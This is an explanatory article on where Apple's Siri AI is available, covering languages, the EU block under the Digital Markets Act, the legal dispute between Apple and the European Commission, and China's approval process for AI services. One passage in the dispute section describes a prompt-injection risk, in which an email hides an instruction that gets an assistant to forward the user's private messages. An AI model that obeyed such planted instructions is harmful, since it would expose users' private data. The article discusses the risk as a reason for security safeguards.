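If Apple were adding languages from easiest to hardest, German should have come early. It is closely related to English and has an enormous amount of text online. The older Siri has spoken it since 2011, so Apple has long experience with German speech, and Apple Intelligence already works in German. German also needs fewer tokens than French or Vietnamese on OpenAI's tokenizer, and apparently fewer than Turkish on most tokenizers.

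Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the rest of the rollout order either way. Japanese and Korean differ from English far more than German does in grammar and script, yet they were in the first batch after English. Norwegian is coming before Swedish and Danish, although its two written standards and strong dialects should make it at least as much work. This makes a legal or commercial reason for German's absence more plausible.

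A technical reason is still possible, because a language is ready only when every part of the assistant works in it. German could do well on most tests and fail badly on one. For example, many German verbs split in two. In *Ruf Anna morgen um halb sieben an* ("Call Anna tomorrow at 6:30"), the verb is *anrufen*, and its first syllable comes at the end, after the name and the time. Current language models handle such sentences easily in writing, but a speech system that starts acting before the user has finished might not. German has not appeared in any of the 27.3 betas, so nobody outside Apple can test this.

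## Where Siri AI is blocked and how the region rule works

Siri AI is unavailable on a device that Apple blocks, even if it supports the user's language. The October language update left the EU block unchanged, as Nicolas pointed out. The table shows how the block applies to each device and gives each operating system's status under the DMA, which explains most of the differences between devices.

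| Device | Operating system | Designated under the DMA | Siri AI in the EU | Siri AI in most other regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iOS | September 2023 | No | Yes |
| iPad | iPadOS | April 2024 | No | Yes |
| Apple Watch | watchOS | No | No | Yes, if the paired iPhone has it |
| Mac | macOS | No | Yes, in a supported language | Yes |
| Vision Pro | visionOS | No | Yes, in a supported language | Yes |

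On its Irish website, Apple describes Siri AI as "not initially available in the EU on iOS, iPadOS and watchOS". The word "initially" implies that Apple expects to lift the block, but it has given no date.

The Vision Pro may support fewer languages than the Mac. Apple's support page lists only nine Apple Intelligence languages for the headset, without Portuguese, Norwegian, Turkish or Vietnamese. Every Siri AI language so far has been an Apple Intelligence language first, so Siri AI may not work in those four languages on a Vision Pro.

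iPhones in the EU have only the older Siri. They also lack the Siri app, the Siri mode in the camera, the new writing functions and the expanded Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera or screen shows. They do get the new photo editing, image generation and browser features. On phones that can run Siri AI, the user has to switch it on, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to return to the older version, labelled Siri Classic in the settings.

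Apple says developers in the EU also cannot test or use the new Siri AI features for their apps on iOS, iPadOS or watchOS. A studio in Hamburg, for example, cannot check on its own iPhones how its app works with the assistant, even if most of its customers are American.

### Why the line falls between devices

Under the DMA, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates a company as a gatekeeper for particular services, and the law's special duties cover only those services. The Commission designated Apple for iOS, the App Store and the Safari browser in September 2023, and added iPadOS in April 2024.

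The iPad was the harder case because iPadOS had too few users. A service normally qualifies for designation if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. iPadOS was close to the monthly user threshold, and the Commission expected it to gain more users. It also had about eleven times the required number of business users. The Commission designated it after an investigation.

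The Commission has not designated macOS or visionOS (Milan, 2026, *These Apple Features Aren't Available in the EU*). Among desktop systems, it designated Microsoft's Windows. The Mac has far fewer users than the iPhone and is presumably below the threshold, and the Vision Pro almost certainly is too. Apple can therefore offer Siri AI on both without having to give rival assistants the same access there under the DMA. The Commission can designate a system that misses the threshold, as it did with the iPad's, so the Mac's exemption may not be permanent.

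An iPad Pro and a MacBook Air with the same M1 chip can both run Siri AI in Zurich, but only the MacBook can in Berlin, so the block does not depend on processing power.

Siri AI is also unavailable on the Apple Watch in the EU, even though the Commission has not designated watchOS either. Apple's reason is that Siri AI on the watch requires a paired iPhone that has Siri AI, and no iPhone in the EU does. If Apple lifts the block on the iPhone, the watch should get the assistant too, without a separate decision from the Commission.

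Reports in June disagreed about whether Siri AI was blocked on the Apple Watch. Apple's headline mentioned only iOS and iPadOS, and The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) wrongly counted the watch among the devices that would get Siri AI. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) correctly listed it as blocked.

CarPlay depends on the iPhone in a similar way, since it puts the phone's functions on a car's screen. Apple advertises Siri AI in CarPlay, but a driver in the EU presumably gets only the older Siri.

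Apple does not sell its new smart home hub, the HomeView, in the EU. The company said this is because Siri AI is not available on iOS there, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). The hub went on sale in eight countries on 13 November and costs $299 in the United States. In *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, Schwuchow (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the hub would ever be sold in the EU.

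It is less certain whether Siri AI is blocked on the Apple TV. The second- and third-generation 4K models gained Siri AI on 13 November, as MacRumors (2026) reported, five months after Apple's statement on the EU. The notice on Apple's Irish website does not list the Apple TV's system as blocked, but this does not prove that Siri AI works on it in Dublin or Berlin.

### How Apple decides who is in the EU

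To apply the block, Apple has to decide which users count as being in the EU. It could go by where the device is, the country of the owner's Apple Account, where they bought the device, or some combination.

Apple refers to "users in the EU" and "EU users" in its June statement, and to "European Union residents" and "users based in the EU" on its support page for Apple Intelligence. The later wording suggests that the rule depends on where people live, not where they are on a given day. Apple doesn't explain in either text what the device checks, although the support page gives an exact test for mainland China.

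Apple last held back AI features in the EU when it launched Apple Intelligence in October 2024, leaving out iPhones and iPads there until the end of March 2025. A reply in *Apple Intelligence regional restrictions* (SashaTheSmasher, 2024), a thread on Apple's user forum, quoted the rule that Apple Intelligence did not work if the user was in the EU and the country of their Apple Account was also in the EU. Because both conditions had to apply, people from the EU could use the features while travelling elsewhere if they had chosen a supported language.

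More recent evidence suggests that the country of the Apple Account matters more. BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* says that users needed only a compatible iPhone, enrolment in the test programme and an Apple Account from outside the EU. A post on Apple's developer forum, *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, describes French Vision Pro owners who did not get the assistant in a test version even with the headset set to English. Apple does not block Siri AI on the Vision Pro in the EU, so this was probably a fault or a temporary limit, but it suggests that the software was checking the account's country.

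Milan also writes that the account's region determines which features are available, and that taking an EU iPhone to Switzerland does not unlock the missing ones. The best-documented example is Visited Places, an Apple Maps feature that records where the user has been. It stays off for EU accounts even abroad, and Apple restricts it to people who live permanently outside the EU. Apple could use the same test for Siri AI, but the Visited Places rule does not prove that it does.

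None of these sources mentions the place of purchase as a condition in the EU. The next table shows what the remaining possibilities would mean for two travellers, each with an account from their home country.

| Possible test | Swiss iPhone owner visiting Munich | German iPhone owner visiting Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Location and account both in the EU (the 2024 rule) | Works | Works |
| Account country alone | Works | Blocked |
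| Location alone | Blocked | Works |

The Swiss visitor can probably keep using Siri AI in Munich. Apple says on its support page that Apple Intelligence will continue to work when users travel to other regions, and Siri AI is built on Apple Intelligence. The 2024 rule and the account test would also allow it.

It is unclear whether Siri AI would work on a German visitor's iPhone in Zurich. Under the 2024 rule it would, but if only the account counts, it would stay blocked for the whole trip. Apple's promise to travellers doesn't resolve this, because it concerns features that already work at home. The visitor could use Siri AI on a Mac, since Apple offers it on the Mac in both Germany and Switzerland.

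### Norway, Switzerland and Turkey

In a footnote to its June statement, Apple lists the 27 EU member states where the block applies. Norway, Switzerland and Turkey are not on the list.

Switzerland is the best-documented case. Two days after Apple's announcement, Swissinfo's *Swiss iPhone users to get access to Siri AI* (2026) reported that iPhone and iPad owners there would get the assistant. In November, *Siri AI lernt neue Sprachen* (Rechsteiner, 2026) described it as available there and discussed only which languages people could use.

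Norway is more closely tied to EU law. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of the EU's single market to countries outside the EU. Apple sometimes applies a block to the whole EEA. Milan gives the example of Tap to Share, which lets a shop's iPhone exchange contact details or a receipt address with a customer's phone. The feature works in Switzerland but is unavailable in Norway and the EU.

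Apple blocks Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, but not in the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which includes Norway. The coming language update, which adds Norwegian, is further evidence that iPhones in Norway are not blocked. Most Norwegian speakers live there, and Apple would have little reason to support the language if they could use it only on a Mac or a Vision Pro. This could change, because the EEA countries outside the EU can adopt EU market laws through their agreement with it.

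Turkey is in neither the EU nor the EEA, and Apple has announced no restriction there. The evidence that Siri AI will be available is less direct than for Switzerland, since Apple promises its AI features only in "most regions" and, as Milan notes, publishes no list of countries for each feature. But Apple is also adding Turkish, and most Turkish speakers live in Turkey.

### Five users

In the following cases, the user is an adult with a compatible, fully updated device and an Apple Account from the country where they live. "Now" means 8 December 2026, before the public release of 27.3.

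| User | Now | Once the four languages arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Mac owner in Berlin | Siri AI in six languages, but not German | Ten languages, still not German |
| iPhone owner in Zurich | Siri AI in six languages, but not German | Ten languages, still not German |
| Turkish speaker with an iPhone in Cologne | No Siri AI | No Siri AI |
| iPhone owner in Istanbul | Siri AI in six languages, but not Turkish | Turkish as well |
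| iPhone owner in Oslo | Siri AI in six languages, but not Norwegian | Norwegian as well |

To use Siri AI, a Mac owner in Berlin has to switch both Siri and the Mac's menus and settings to English or French, because the device language must match Siri's. It is uncertain how well Siri AI handles German emails when set to English, but it may be better at finding a message than at imitating the user's German style.

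The Berliner also cannot continue a Mac conversation on an iPhone, because Apple withholds the Siri app from iPhones in the EU. The 27.3 update will help if they speak Turkish or Vietnamese, but it does not add German.

Apple blocks Siri AI on iPhones in Berlin but not in Zurich, and German is unavailable in both cities. Rechsteiner noted that the October update made Siri AI usable in a Swiss national language for the first time, which mainly benefits the French-speaking west of the country. People in German-speaking Switzerland, Italian-speaking Ticino and trilingual Graubünden still have to use one of the six supported languages. For many in Zurich that will mean English, as it has since September. Unlike iPhone owners in Berlin, they can use the assistant in the camera, in the car and on a paired Apple Watch.

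Even after Siri AI adds Turkish, a Turkish speaker in Cologne will not be able to use it on their iPhone, because the phone fails the region condition. They can keep using the older Siri and the Apple Intelligence features that support Turkish, such as translation in Messages. If they also own a compatible Mac, they should be able to use Siri AI there in Turkish after the update. An Apple Watch would not help, because it depends on the iPhone, where Siri AI is blocked.

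An iPhone owner in Istanbul can already use Siri AI in English. Once Apple releases iOS 27.3, they can use it in Turkish by installing the update and setting both the phone and Siri to Turkish. If they visit a relative in Cologne, Siri AI will probably keep working on their phone, even though Apple blocks it on the relative's.

An iPhone owner in Oslo can use Siri AI in English now and in Norwegian after the update. A Norwegian living in Sweden with a Swedish account would have to use a Mac or wait for Apple to lift the EU block.

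## The dispute between Apple and the European Commission

Apple blames the DMA for keeping Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces the law, replies that Apple alone made that decision. They disagree about what Article 6(7) of the DMA requires and about a compliance plan whose details are not public.

### What Article 6(7) requires

Article 6(7) bars gatekeepers that run an operating system from giving their own apps and devices abilities that they deny to other companies' products. According to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, a gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features of the operating system that its own services use. This access must be good enough for them to compete on equal terms.

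Apple therefore has to share more as its own services gain abilities, but it does not have to give rivals any ability those services lack. If Siri AI can search a user's messages through iOS, ChatGPT or an assistant from a small European company must be able to search them too, provided the user agrees. The older Siri mostly handled short commands, so Apple had less to share.

Under an exception in Article 6(7), quoted in the legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software. The gatekeeper has to justify those measures.

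How much the clause allows depends on what "integrity" means, and the Commission has interpreted the word narrowly before. In an earlier decision on how iPhones must work with other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices, it found that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access and had rejected both. It also said Apple could not exclude other companies merely because it did not trust them, since nobody outside Apple can verify that judgement. Apple's objections in the Siri AI dispute are about privacy and security, so on this reading the clause does little to support them.

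Article 6(7) does not forbid Apple from launching Siri AI in the EU, but Apple risks a fine if it does so without opening the same features to rivals. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, or up to 20 percent for repeated breaches.

### The recipe request on a rival assistant

The Commission has not published a list of what Apple would have to share, but it has published one for Google, in a binding decision of 16 July 2026 that it explains in *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The decision covers eleven Android features that AI assistants need, many of which Google reserves almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. The decision does not bind Apple, but it is the best available guide to what the Commission would require of Apple, because it applies the same article to the same kind of product.

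The table uses the earlier example of a request that puts the ingredients of a relative's recipe on the grocery list. It shows what a rival assistant would need to carry out that request on an iPhone if the Commission applied the Android measures there.

| Step | What Siri AI uses | What Google must open on Android |
|---|---|---|
| Start the request | "Hey Siri" or the side button | The home button, and voice activation with the rival's own wake word |
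| Find the message and the email | The Spotlight index | Central access to data that apps store on the device |
| Work out what the user wants | Apple's models on the device and on servers | Google's on-device models, or the resources to run the rival's own |
| Add the ingredients to the list | The App Toolbox | Actions inside other apps, including several of Google's |

Google must open Gmail, Calendar, Messages and other apps to rivals. By analogy, Apple would have to let a rival search Mail and Messages and write to Reminders. Google must also give rivals any new function of these eleven features at the same time as its own services get it.

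A rival can read an app's stored data or use its actions only if both the user and the app's developer have chosen to make them available to AI assistants. A bank, for example, does not have to let assistants make transfers through its app.

A rival assistant has to see a text message on the screen to answer a question about it. Under the July decision, Google must give rivals the same live access to the screen, microphone and camera that its own services have, with the same conditions on user consent.

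The most far-reaching measure is screen automation, in which an assistant operates an app in a separate virtual window by imitating the user's taps. The assistant can, for example, order groceries while the user does something else. Apple says Siri AI works through actions that apps offer. If it works only that way, Article 6(7) would not oblige Apple to allow screen automation, because it entitles rivals only to what Apple's own services have.

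Google may require rivals to pass a certification for privacy, security and integrity for five of the most sensitive features. These include stored app data, actions inside apps and screen automation, but not live access to the screen. Google and independent bodies will run the certification and must decide on each application within four weeks.

*Keeping the Gate* points out that the Commission's April draft had no such certification, and that the certification fits badly with the earlier decision on Apple, which denied gatekeepers any discretion over who gets access. According to the analysis, the more likely explanation is that the Commission now sees AI assistants as riskier than watches and headphones, and the less likely one is that it sees no problem in letting Google screen its rivals. If the first explanation is right, Apple could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

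### Apple's case

In its June statement, Apple said that it had proposed several solutions to EU regulators over the preceding months and that they had accepted none. It described two parts of its proposals, a piece of software and a schedule.

Apple's proposed Trusted System Agent is software that would sit between a rival assistant and the user's device. It would give the assistant the same abilities as Siri AI without direct access to everything stored on the device. According to a Financial Times report quoted by the Apple commentator John Gruber (2026), Apple first proposed it in November 2025 but had not begun to build it by July because it wanted assurances from the EU first. trend's *KI-Siri* (2026), an Austrian news agency report, adds that rivals' models could answer users' requests but would not keep any data.

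In the recipe example, the agent would presumably find the message and the email, pass the relevant passages to the rival's model, and carry out the model's instruction to update the list, so the rival would never hold the whole mailbox. This is a reconstruction from brief descriptions, and the real design may differ.

The schedule was more contentious. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the agent over 18 months. If that period had started with the release of iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, it would have ended in March 2028.

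Apple says the Commission insisted on direct access for rivals as soon as Siri AI launched, without the protections Apple considers essential. Gruber, who takes Apple's side, says Apple sent a team that included engineers to Brussels last winter to ask whether the agent would comply with the DMA if Apple built it. The Commission told them, in effect, to build it first and wait for a verdict that would take competitors' views into account. Apple, he says, did not want to spend up to two years on a system for the EU alone without knowing whether it would be acceptable.

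Article 8(3) of the DMA lets a gatekeeper request a formal assessment of measures it intends to take, although the Commission may decline. It is unclear whether Apple made such a request or only raised the idea in meetings.

Apple sees two dangers in opening up these features, the first of which is to privacy. Apple promises that its own AI servers do not keep personal data, but a rival might store whatever it reads on the phone on its servers. *Joswiak carga contra Bruselas sobre Siri AI en Europa* (Aznar, 2026) reports that Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, made this the main complaint, saying that the Commission was asking for something that put users' privacy at risk.

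The second danger is that someone hijacks the assistant. Apple notes that security researchers have already made AI systems steal passwords and photos and alter files without the user's consent. For instance, an attacker might hide an instruction in an email to forward the user's private messages, and an assistant that can both read mail and send messages might follow it.

This risk is real, but it also applies to Siri AI, which reads the same emails and can take many of the same actions. It is therefore a reason to require safeguards of every assistant, though it does not by itself justify giving Apple's assistant the features first.

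### The Commission's reply

The Commission answered the next day. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stops Apple from introducing new products. According to Regnier, Apple had not looked for a compliant solution and had only asked for an 18-month exemption, which would have denied other AI assistants an equal chance with iPhone users. He said the Commission would not give exemptions, just as a police officer would not excuse a driver from the speed limit.

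Regnier also said at the press conference that Apple had been "simply unable" to develop solutions that met essential EU privacy and security standards, according to a transcript in *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. So the Commission also presents itself as protecting users' data. It expects Apple to find an open and safe way to share features, while Apple argues that the Commission rejected the safe way.

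The Commission later set out its position on its question-and-answer page, which Lefebvre (2026) reported in *Siri AI en Europe* on the French site MacGeneration on 18 August. On the page itself, the Commission calls it "incorrect" that the DMA has stopped the release. It says that Apple asked for an exemption of "18+ months" but developed no concrete proposal that would comply with the law. In its view, the exemption would have been illegal and might have entrenched Apple's position in a market that is only now forming.

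The Commission is impatient mainly because people who had spent 18 months getting used to Siri AI, with their apps already connected to it, would have less reason to try a competitor. The DMA sets rules in advance so that regulators do not have to wait until one company dominates a market and then spend years trying to undo that dominance.

Regnier's comparison with the speed limit is harder to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of Google. The July decision gives Google more than 12 months, until 1 August 2027, to open most of the eleven features, and more than 24 months, until 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Apple wanted 18 months. Google can keep offering Gemini in the EU while it makes these changes.

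The two cases differ legally. The Commission did not exempt Google from anything, and a decision of this kind does not determine whether Google has complied so far. Apple wanted the Commission to accept in advance that a new product would start with an advantage. For users in the EU, however, the result would have been much the same, with the platform owner's assistant arriving first and other assistants getting equal access later.

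### The talks since June

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the dispute by video on 30 June. Two people familiar with the talks told the Financial Times that Cook and Virkkunen had discussed how Apple could launch Siri AI in Europe without being fined. An EU spokesperson called the exchange "constructive" and said work was continuing. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that neither side said what they had agreed, and inferred that they had agreed very little.

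The Financial Times reported that by then Commission officials had received hundreds of emails from consumers who accused Brussels of depriving them of a new technology, and that one spokesperson had received several death threats.

The July decision on Google showed what the Commission might ask of Apple. In its announcement, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the Commission stressed that the measures included "robust safeguards" for privacy, device integrity and security. Apple did not publicly change its position. According to *trend*, Apple said over the summer that the Commission had not taken up its proposal but that the offer still stood.

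*Apple-KI* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reported on 5 October that the negotiations were stalling and that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would have to keep waiting. Apple's talk of "a path forward" with the regulators does not indicate progress, because Apple had already used the phrase in its June statement, where it also admitted that it had no timeline.

The latest statement came on 8 December from John Ternus, who succeeded Cook in September. At the opening of Apple's European developer centre in Berlin, he said that Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone while preserving privacy and security, and that it was working on this. The quoted remarks contain no date and no reference to an agreement, so they do not support one version of trend's headline, which has Ternus announcing an EU launch.

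The tone of the dispute has improved. In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, complained of the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively". Apple now describes the talks as constructive, according to *trend*. But it still argues that the Commission wants iPhones and iPads opened completely to other companies' assistants, and makes privacy a condition of any launch.

The Commission could end the uncertainty by opening a formal proceeding to specify what Apple must do, as it did with Google. Its question-and-answer page lists two proceedings on AI assistants, both concerning Google. Such a proceeding takes up to six months, so one opened in mid-December 2026 would produce binding measures by about mid-June 2027. Apple would then need time to implement them. An agreement in the current talks could be faster, especially if it let Apple launch before all the work was finished, but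 the Commission refused to allow such an early launch in June.

### What outside analysts say

Gruber calls the Commission's policy "indefensible on practical grounds" and says it does not benefit Europeans. He also doubts that Apple would ever accept terms like those the Commission has set for Android, citing "unrestricted background execution", which would let rivals' assistants keep running while the user does something else. The final Android terms are less sweeping. They give other companies' apps the same background access as Google's own, under objective and non-discriminatory rules, so Google could keep a limit that also applied to its own apps.

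Euronews (2026) raises a broader doubt about the DMA, because the Commission's 83-page three-year review of the law does not seem to rest on hard economic figures or a quantified comparison of costs and benefits. For Siri AI, the drawback for users is easy to see, because they can't use the product. The benefit would be better or cheaper rival assistants, which is hard to measure because they do not yet exist in this form.

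Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, makes the economic case for acting now, arguing that AI assistants are becoming the main way people write messages, schedule appointments, plan trips and shop. If so, a company that controls which assistant works properly on a phone can also influence which shops, airlines and apps its users choose. That makes early access for rivals more valuable than it would be for an ordinary app.

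*Apple blames DMA for delaying Siri AI in Europe*, an online repost of excerpts from a news article, quotes Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a group that campaigns for civil liberties online. Penfrat calls Apple's decision "very much a lobbying tactic" meant to make the Commission tolerate a breach of the DMA. The angry emails to Brussels show that the decision put pressure on the Commission, but they don't show that Apple intended this. If it is a tactic, it also costs Apple sales of its new HomeView hub, which the company is keeping off the EU market because of the dispute.

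Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, says that Apple is making an exception to its own long-standing privacy and security model to stay relevant in AI. An assistant that reads across apps and acts inside them creates new risks whoever makes it, so some of the danger that Apple attributes to the DMA comes from the kind of product Apple has built.

*Keeping the Gate* criticises the Commission for being too lenient with Google. It notes that the features open to certification are nearly the same as those most valuable to a rival, and that Google will help decide which competitors qualify. Some criteria, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are too vague for a regulator to test. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. If Apple obtained similar terms, rivals might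 be entitled to equal access but still wait a long time to get it.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement is about wording. Apple says it cannot launch "due to" the DMA, and the Commission says that nothing in the DMA prohibits a launch. Both statements can be true, because the law allows Siri AI if Apple shares its features, and Apple declines to launch on those terms. Lefebvre notes that Apple's argument starts from a real legal duty.

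The 18-month period that Apple calls a gradual rollout is probably what the Commission calls an exemption. During that period, Siri AI would have had at least some abilities that its rivals lacked. Apple has not said which features it would have opened first, so it is unclear how large the gap would have been.

Apple and the Commission contradict each other on how concrete Apple's proposal was. According to Gruber, Apple described it as quite detailed at a press briefing in June. A Commission official told the Financial Times that contact on the idea had been limited and that the Commission had received no details beyond the general concept. Gruber finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record and the official did not. But the Commission has also gone on the record, stating on its website that Apple developed no concrete proposal.

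Apple and the Commission may be describing the same presentation. Engineers can explain at length what a system would do without providing a specification that a regulator or competitor could test. Since Apple had not started building the agent, the Commission had no working version to examine.

Apple and the Commission also disagree about how much access rivals must get. Apple says they must get "nearly unlimited access", with assistants acting without the user's ongoing visibility and control. The Commission says they must get equivalent features, subject to consent. The Android decision partly supports each side. Users and developers can withhold data and actions, so access is far from unlimited. But screen automation runs in the background once the user has agreed to it, so the user may not see each step.

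Timing may explain part of the mismatch. When Apple issued its statement in June, the Commission's most recent text on AI assistants was the April draft for Android, which did not include certification. Apple's description was probably closer to the Commission's position then than it is now.

The hardest question is whether Apple may forbid rivals from keeping users' data. Under the earlier decision on Apple, it probably could not, because data protection was not a valid ground for limiting access. Under the Google decision, a gatekeeper can set privacy standards for the most sensitive features, as long as the standards are objective and treat all rivals alike. If Siri AI also had to go through the Trusted System Agent, under the same limits as rivals, Apple could argue that everyone had equal access, but if only rivals had to, they could complain of getting a slower or weaker version.

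Four sets of documents would settle most of this.

| Open question | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How detailed was Apple's proposal? | The material that Apple presented in Brussels from November 2025 on |
| Did Apple ask for an exemption or offer access in stages? | The 18-month plan, with a date for each feature |
| What did the Commission demand, and why did it refuse? | Its written replies to Apple and the minutes of their meetings |
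| Can Apple set privacy conditions for rivals? | The full reasoning behind the Google decision, or a similar decision on iOS |

The Commission has said it will publish a non-confidential version of the Google decision. Apple could release its own proposal and schedule at any time.

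## Traditional Chinese and the missing Simplified Chinese

Apple has promised Traditional Chinese for Siri AI with the 27.3 update, due in December, but has given no date for Simplified Chinese. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional characters, while mainland China and Singapore use Simplified ones, which generally have fewer strokes. "Dragon", for example, is 龍 in Traditional and 龙 in Simplified.

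### Mandarin and Cantonese

People who write in Traditional characters do not all speak the same language. Most people in Taiwan speak Mandarin, and most in Hong Kong and Macau speak Cantonese. A speaker of one cannot understand the other without learning it.

Siri AI supports Cantonese, at least in the test version. 森焱 (2026), in *教學：Apple 廣東話 Siri 登場 必學三步啟用廣東話 實測影茶記單識得拆帳*, tried it for the Hong Kong site unwire.hk two days after the first 27.3 beta came out there. The tester set the iPhone to Traditional Chinese (Hong Kong) and Siri to "Chinese (Cantonese – Hong Kong)", then asked it aloud to find cat pictures in the photo library. For a harder test, the tester captured a concert poster with dates from December to February and typed a request to put the date in the calendar. Siri asked in Cantonese which date to add, using *邊一日* for "which day" instead of the Mandarin *哪一天*.

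This was one person's short trial of an unfinished version. It confirms that the Cantonese option exists and can handle an ambiguous request, but it doesn't measure how often Siri mishears people.

The evidence for Taiwanese Mandarin is less direct. *iOS 27.2上線* (林, 2026) reported that Apple also published its October promise on its Taiwanese website. Taiwan has about three times as many people as Hong Kong, so Apple would have little reason to add Traditional Chinese without Taiwanese Mandarin. But Apple treats the varieties separately. Its *iOS and iPadOS 26* lists mainland Mandarin and two kinds of Cantonese for Live Captions, which displays speech as text, but not Taiwanese Mandarin.

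Cantonese speakers in Macau can presumably use the Hong Kong setting. Most Cantonese speakers, however, live in mainland China, mainly in Guangdong province. They write in Simplified characters, and Apple does not offer them Siri AI.

### Two separate gaps

Siri AI does not support Simplified Chinese anywhere. In mainland China, it is also unavailable in every other language.

The mainland restriction does not depend on language. According to 凤凰网's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026), the older Apple Intelligence features coming to mainland iPhones will work when the phone and Siri are set to either Simplified Chinese or English. Siri AI has supported English since September, but a mainland iPhone set to English still won't have it.

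The absence of Simplified Chinese is harder to explain. Apple Intelligence supported it first and added Traditional Chinese in November 2025 (Apple, 2025). Simplified Chinese also needs fewer tokens than Traditional on OpenAI's tokenizer. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to be why Apple reversed the order with Siri AI.

A commercial reason is more plausible. Most people who read Simplified Chinese live in mainland China, so supporting it now would help only the much smaller number elsewhere. But Apple offered Simplified Chinese in Apple Intelligence abroad well before any mainland launch, despite the same limited audience. Apple has not said why it is taking a different approach with Siri AI.

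### How China approves an AI service

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities.

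In practice, "filing" works as a permit. The provider submits its model and test results, officials check them, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the names of accepted services. A company that launches without filing risks an order to suspend the service.

The assessment mostly tests what a model will and won't write. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), a document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to 90 percent of a sample. In separate tests, the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones.

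The same document directed companies that build on another firm's model to choose one the authorities had already accepted. This matters for Apple because, outside China, Siri can pass questions to ChatGPT. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so Apple needed a Chinese partner to provide a similar function there.

### What Apple has had approved

In March 2026, Apple Intelligence went live in China by mistake, according to heise's *Apple Intelligence: False start in China* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The features had been ready to launch for months, but Apple still had no licence.

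| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March | Apple Intelligence goes live in mainland China by mistake |
| July | The internet regulator lists Apple Intelligence among accepted AI services that run on phones |
| Late September | Licence records for several mainland iPhones show filing numbers for Apple's model and two from Alibaba |
| 15 October | Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, confirms approval for a first set of features |
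| 31 October | Apple announces a December launch |
| 4 November | Developers in China can test the features in the 27.3 beta |
| 8 December | The release candidate arrives, still without Siri AI |

Most of these dates come from *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), which Cook spoke to in Shanghai. The licences in the September entry are those a phone needs to connect to Chinese networks.

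When the July listing appeared, *Apple clears biggest hurdle to bringing Apple Intelligence to China* (Pandey, 2026) described it as clearance to launch. But in mid-October the South China Morning Post reported that regulators had approved the use of Alibaba's models, and it called the July decision preliminary, according to *Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

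So far, the approval covers only iPhones. Apple says iPads, Macs and its other devices still need clearance in mainland China, even for the older features.

### Apple's Chinese partners

In the mainland version, Apple's own models, adapted for mainland users, run on the phone and handle tasks such as translation and removing people from the background of a photo. For questions that need more knowledge or longer answers, users can turn to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

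Qwen answers questions that Siri passes on, writes text and creates images in Writing Tools, and identifies objects in front of the camera. Siri asks for permission before it sends Qwen a request, and users can leave the connection off. 爱范儿 reports that Apple uses several Qwen models and will update them over time. Baidu, the Chinese search company that earlier rumours had linked to the project, only searches for images that match what the camera sees.

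Mainland users also get a new look for Siri, typed requests and better handling of follow-up questions. They do not get the separate Siri app, as 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026) noted, citing MacRumors.

A user in Shanghai can ask Siri for a recipe and let Qwen write one. But unlike Siri AI in the earlier example, this Siri cannot find a relative's recipe in the user's messages and mail.

### What Siri AI would still need

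Apple says only that it is working through regulatory requirements. The difficulty may be that the July listing was for AI that runs on the phone, whereas Siri AI, according to Apple, also relies on the company's server models. Apple would probably have to file those separately.

Apple's largest model is a particular problem because it runs in Google's data centres, and Google Cloud has none in mainland China. Apple could run the model in another company's data centre, replace it with a Chinese model, or release a weaker Siri AI that works mostly on the device. Using Qwen for the hardest requests would go further than the present arrangement, because Qwen would have to choose actions in apps and handle passages from the user's messages.

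This is an inference from the design. Regulators may have other objections or want to examine how an assistant handles private messages, or Apple may have filed the older features first because it finished them first.

### Simplified Chinese speakers outside the mainland

People in Singapore, Taiwan or the United States who prefer Simplified Chinese can already use Apple Intelligence in that language, including for translation, writing help and summaries. To use Siri AI, they have to switch to one of its six languages, which for most will mean English.

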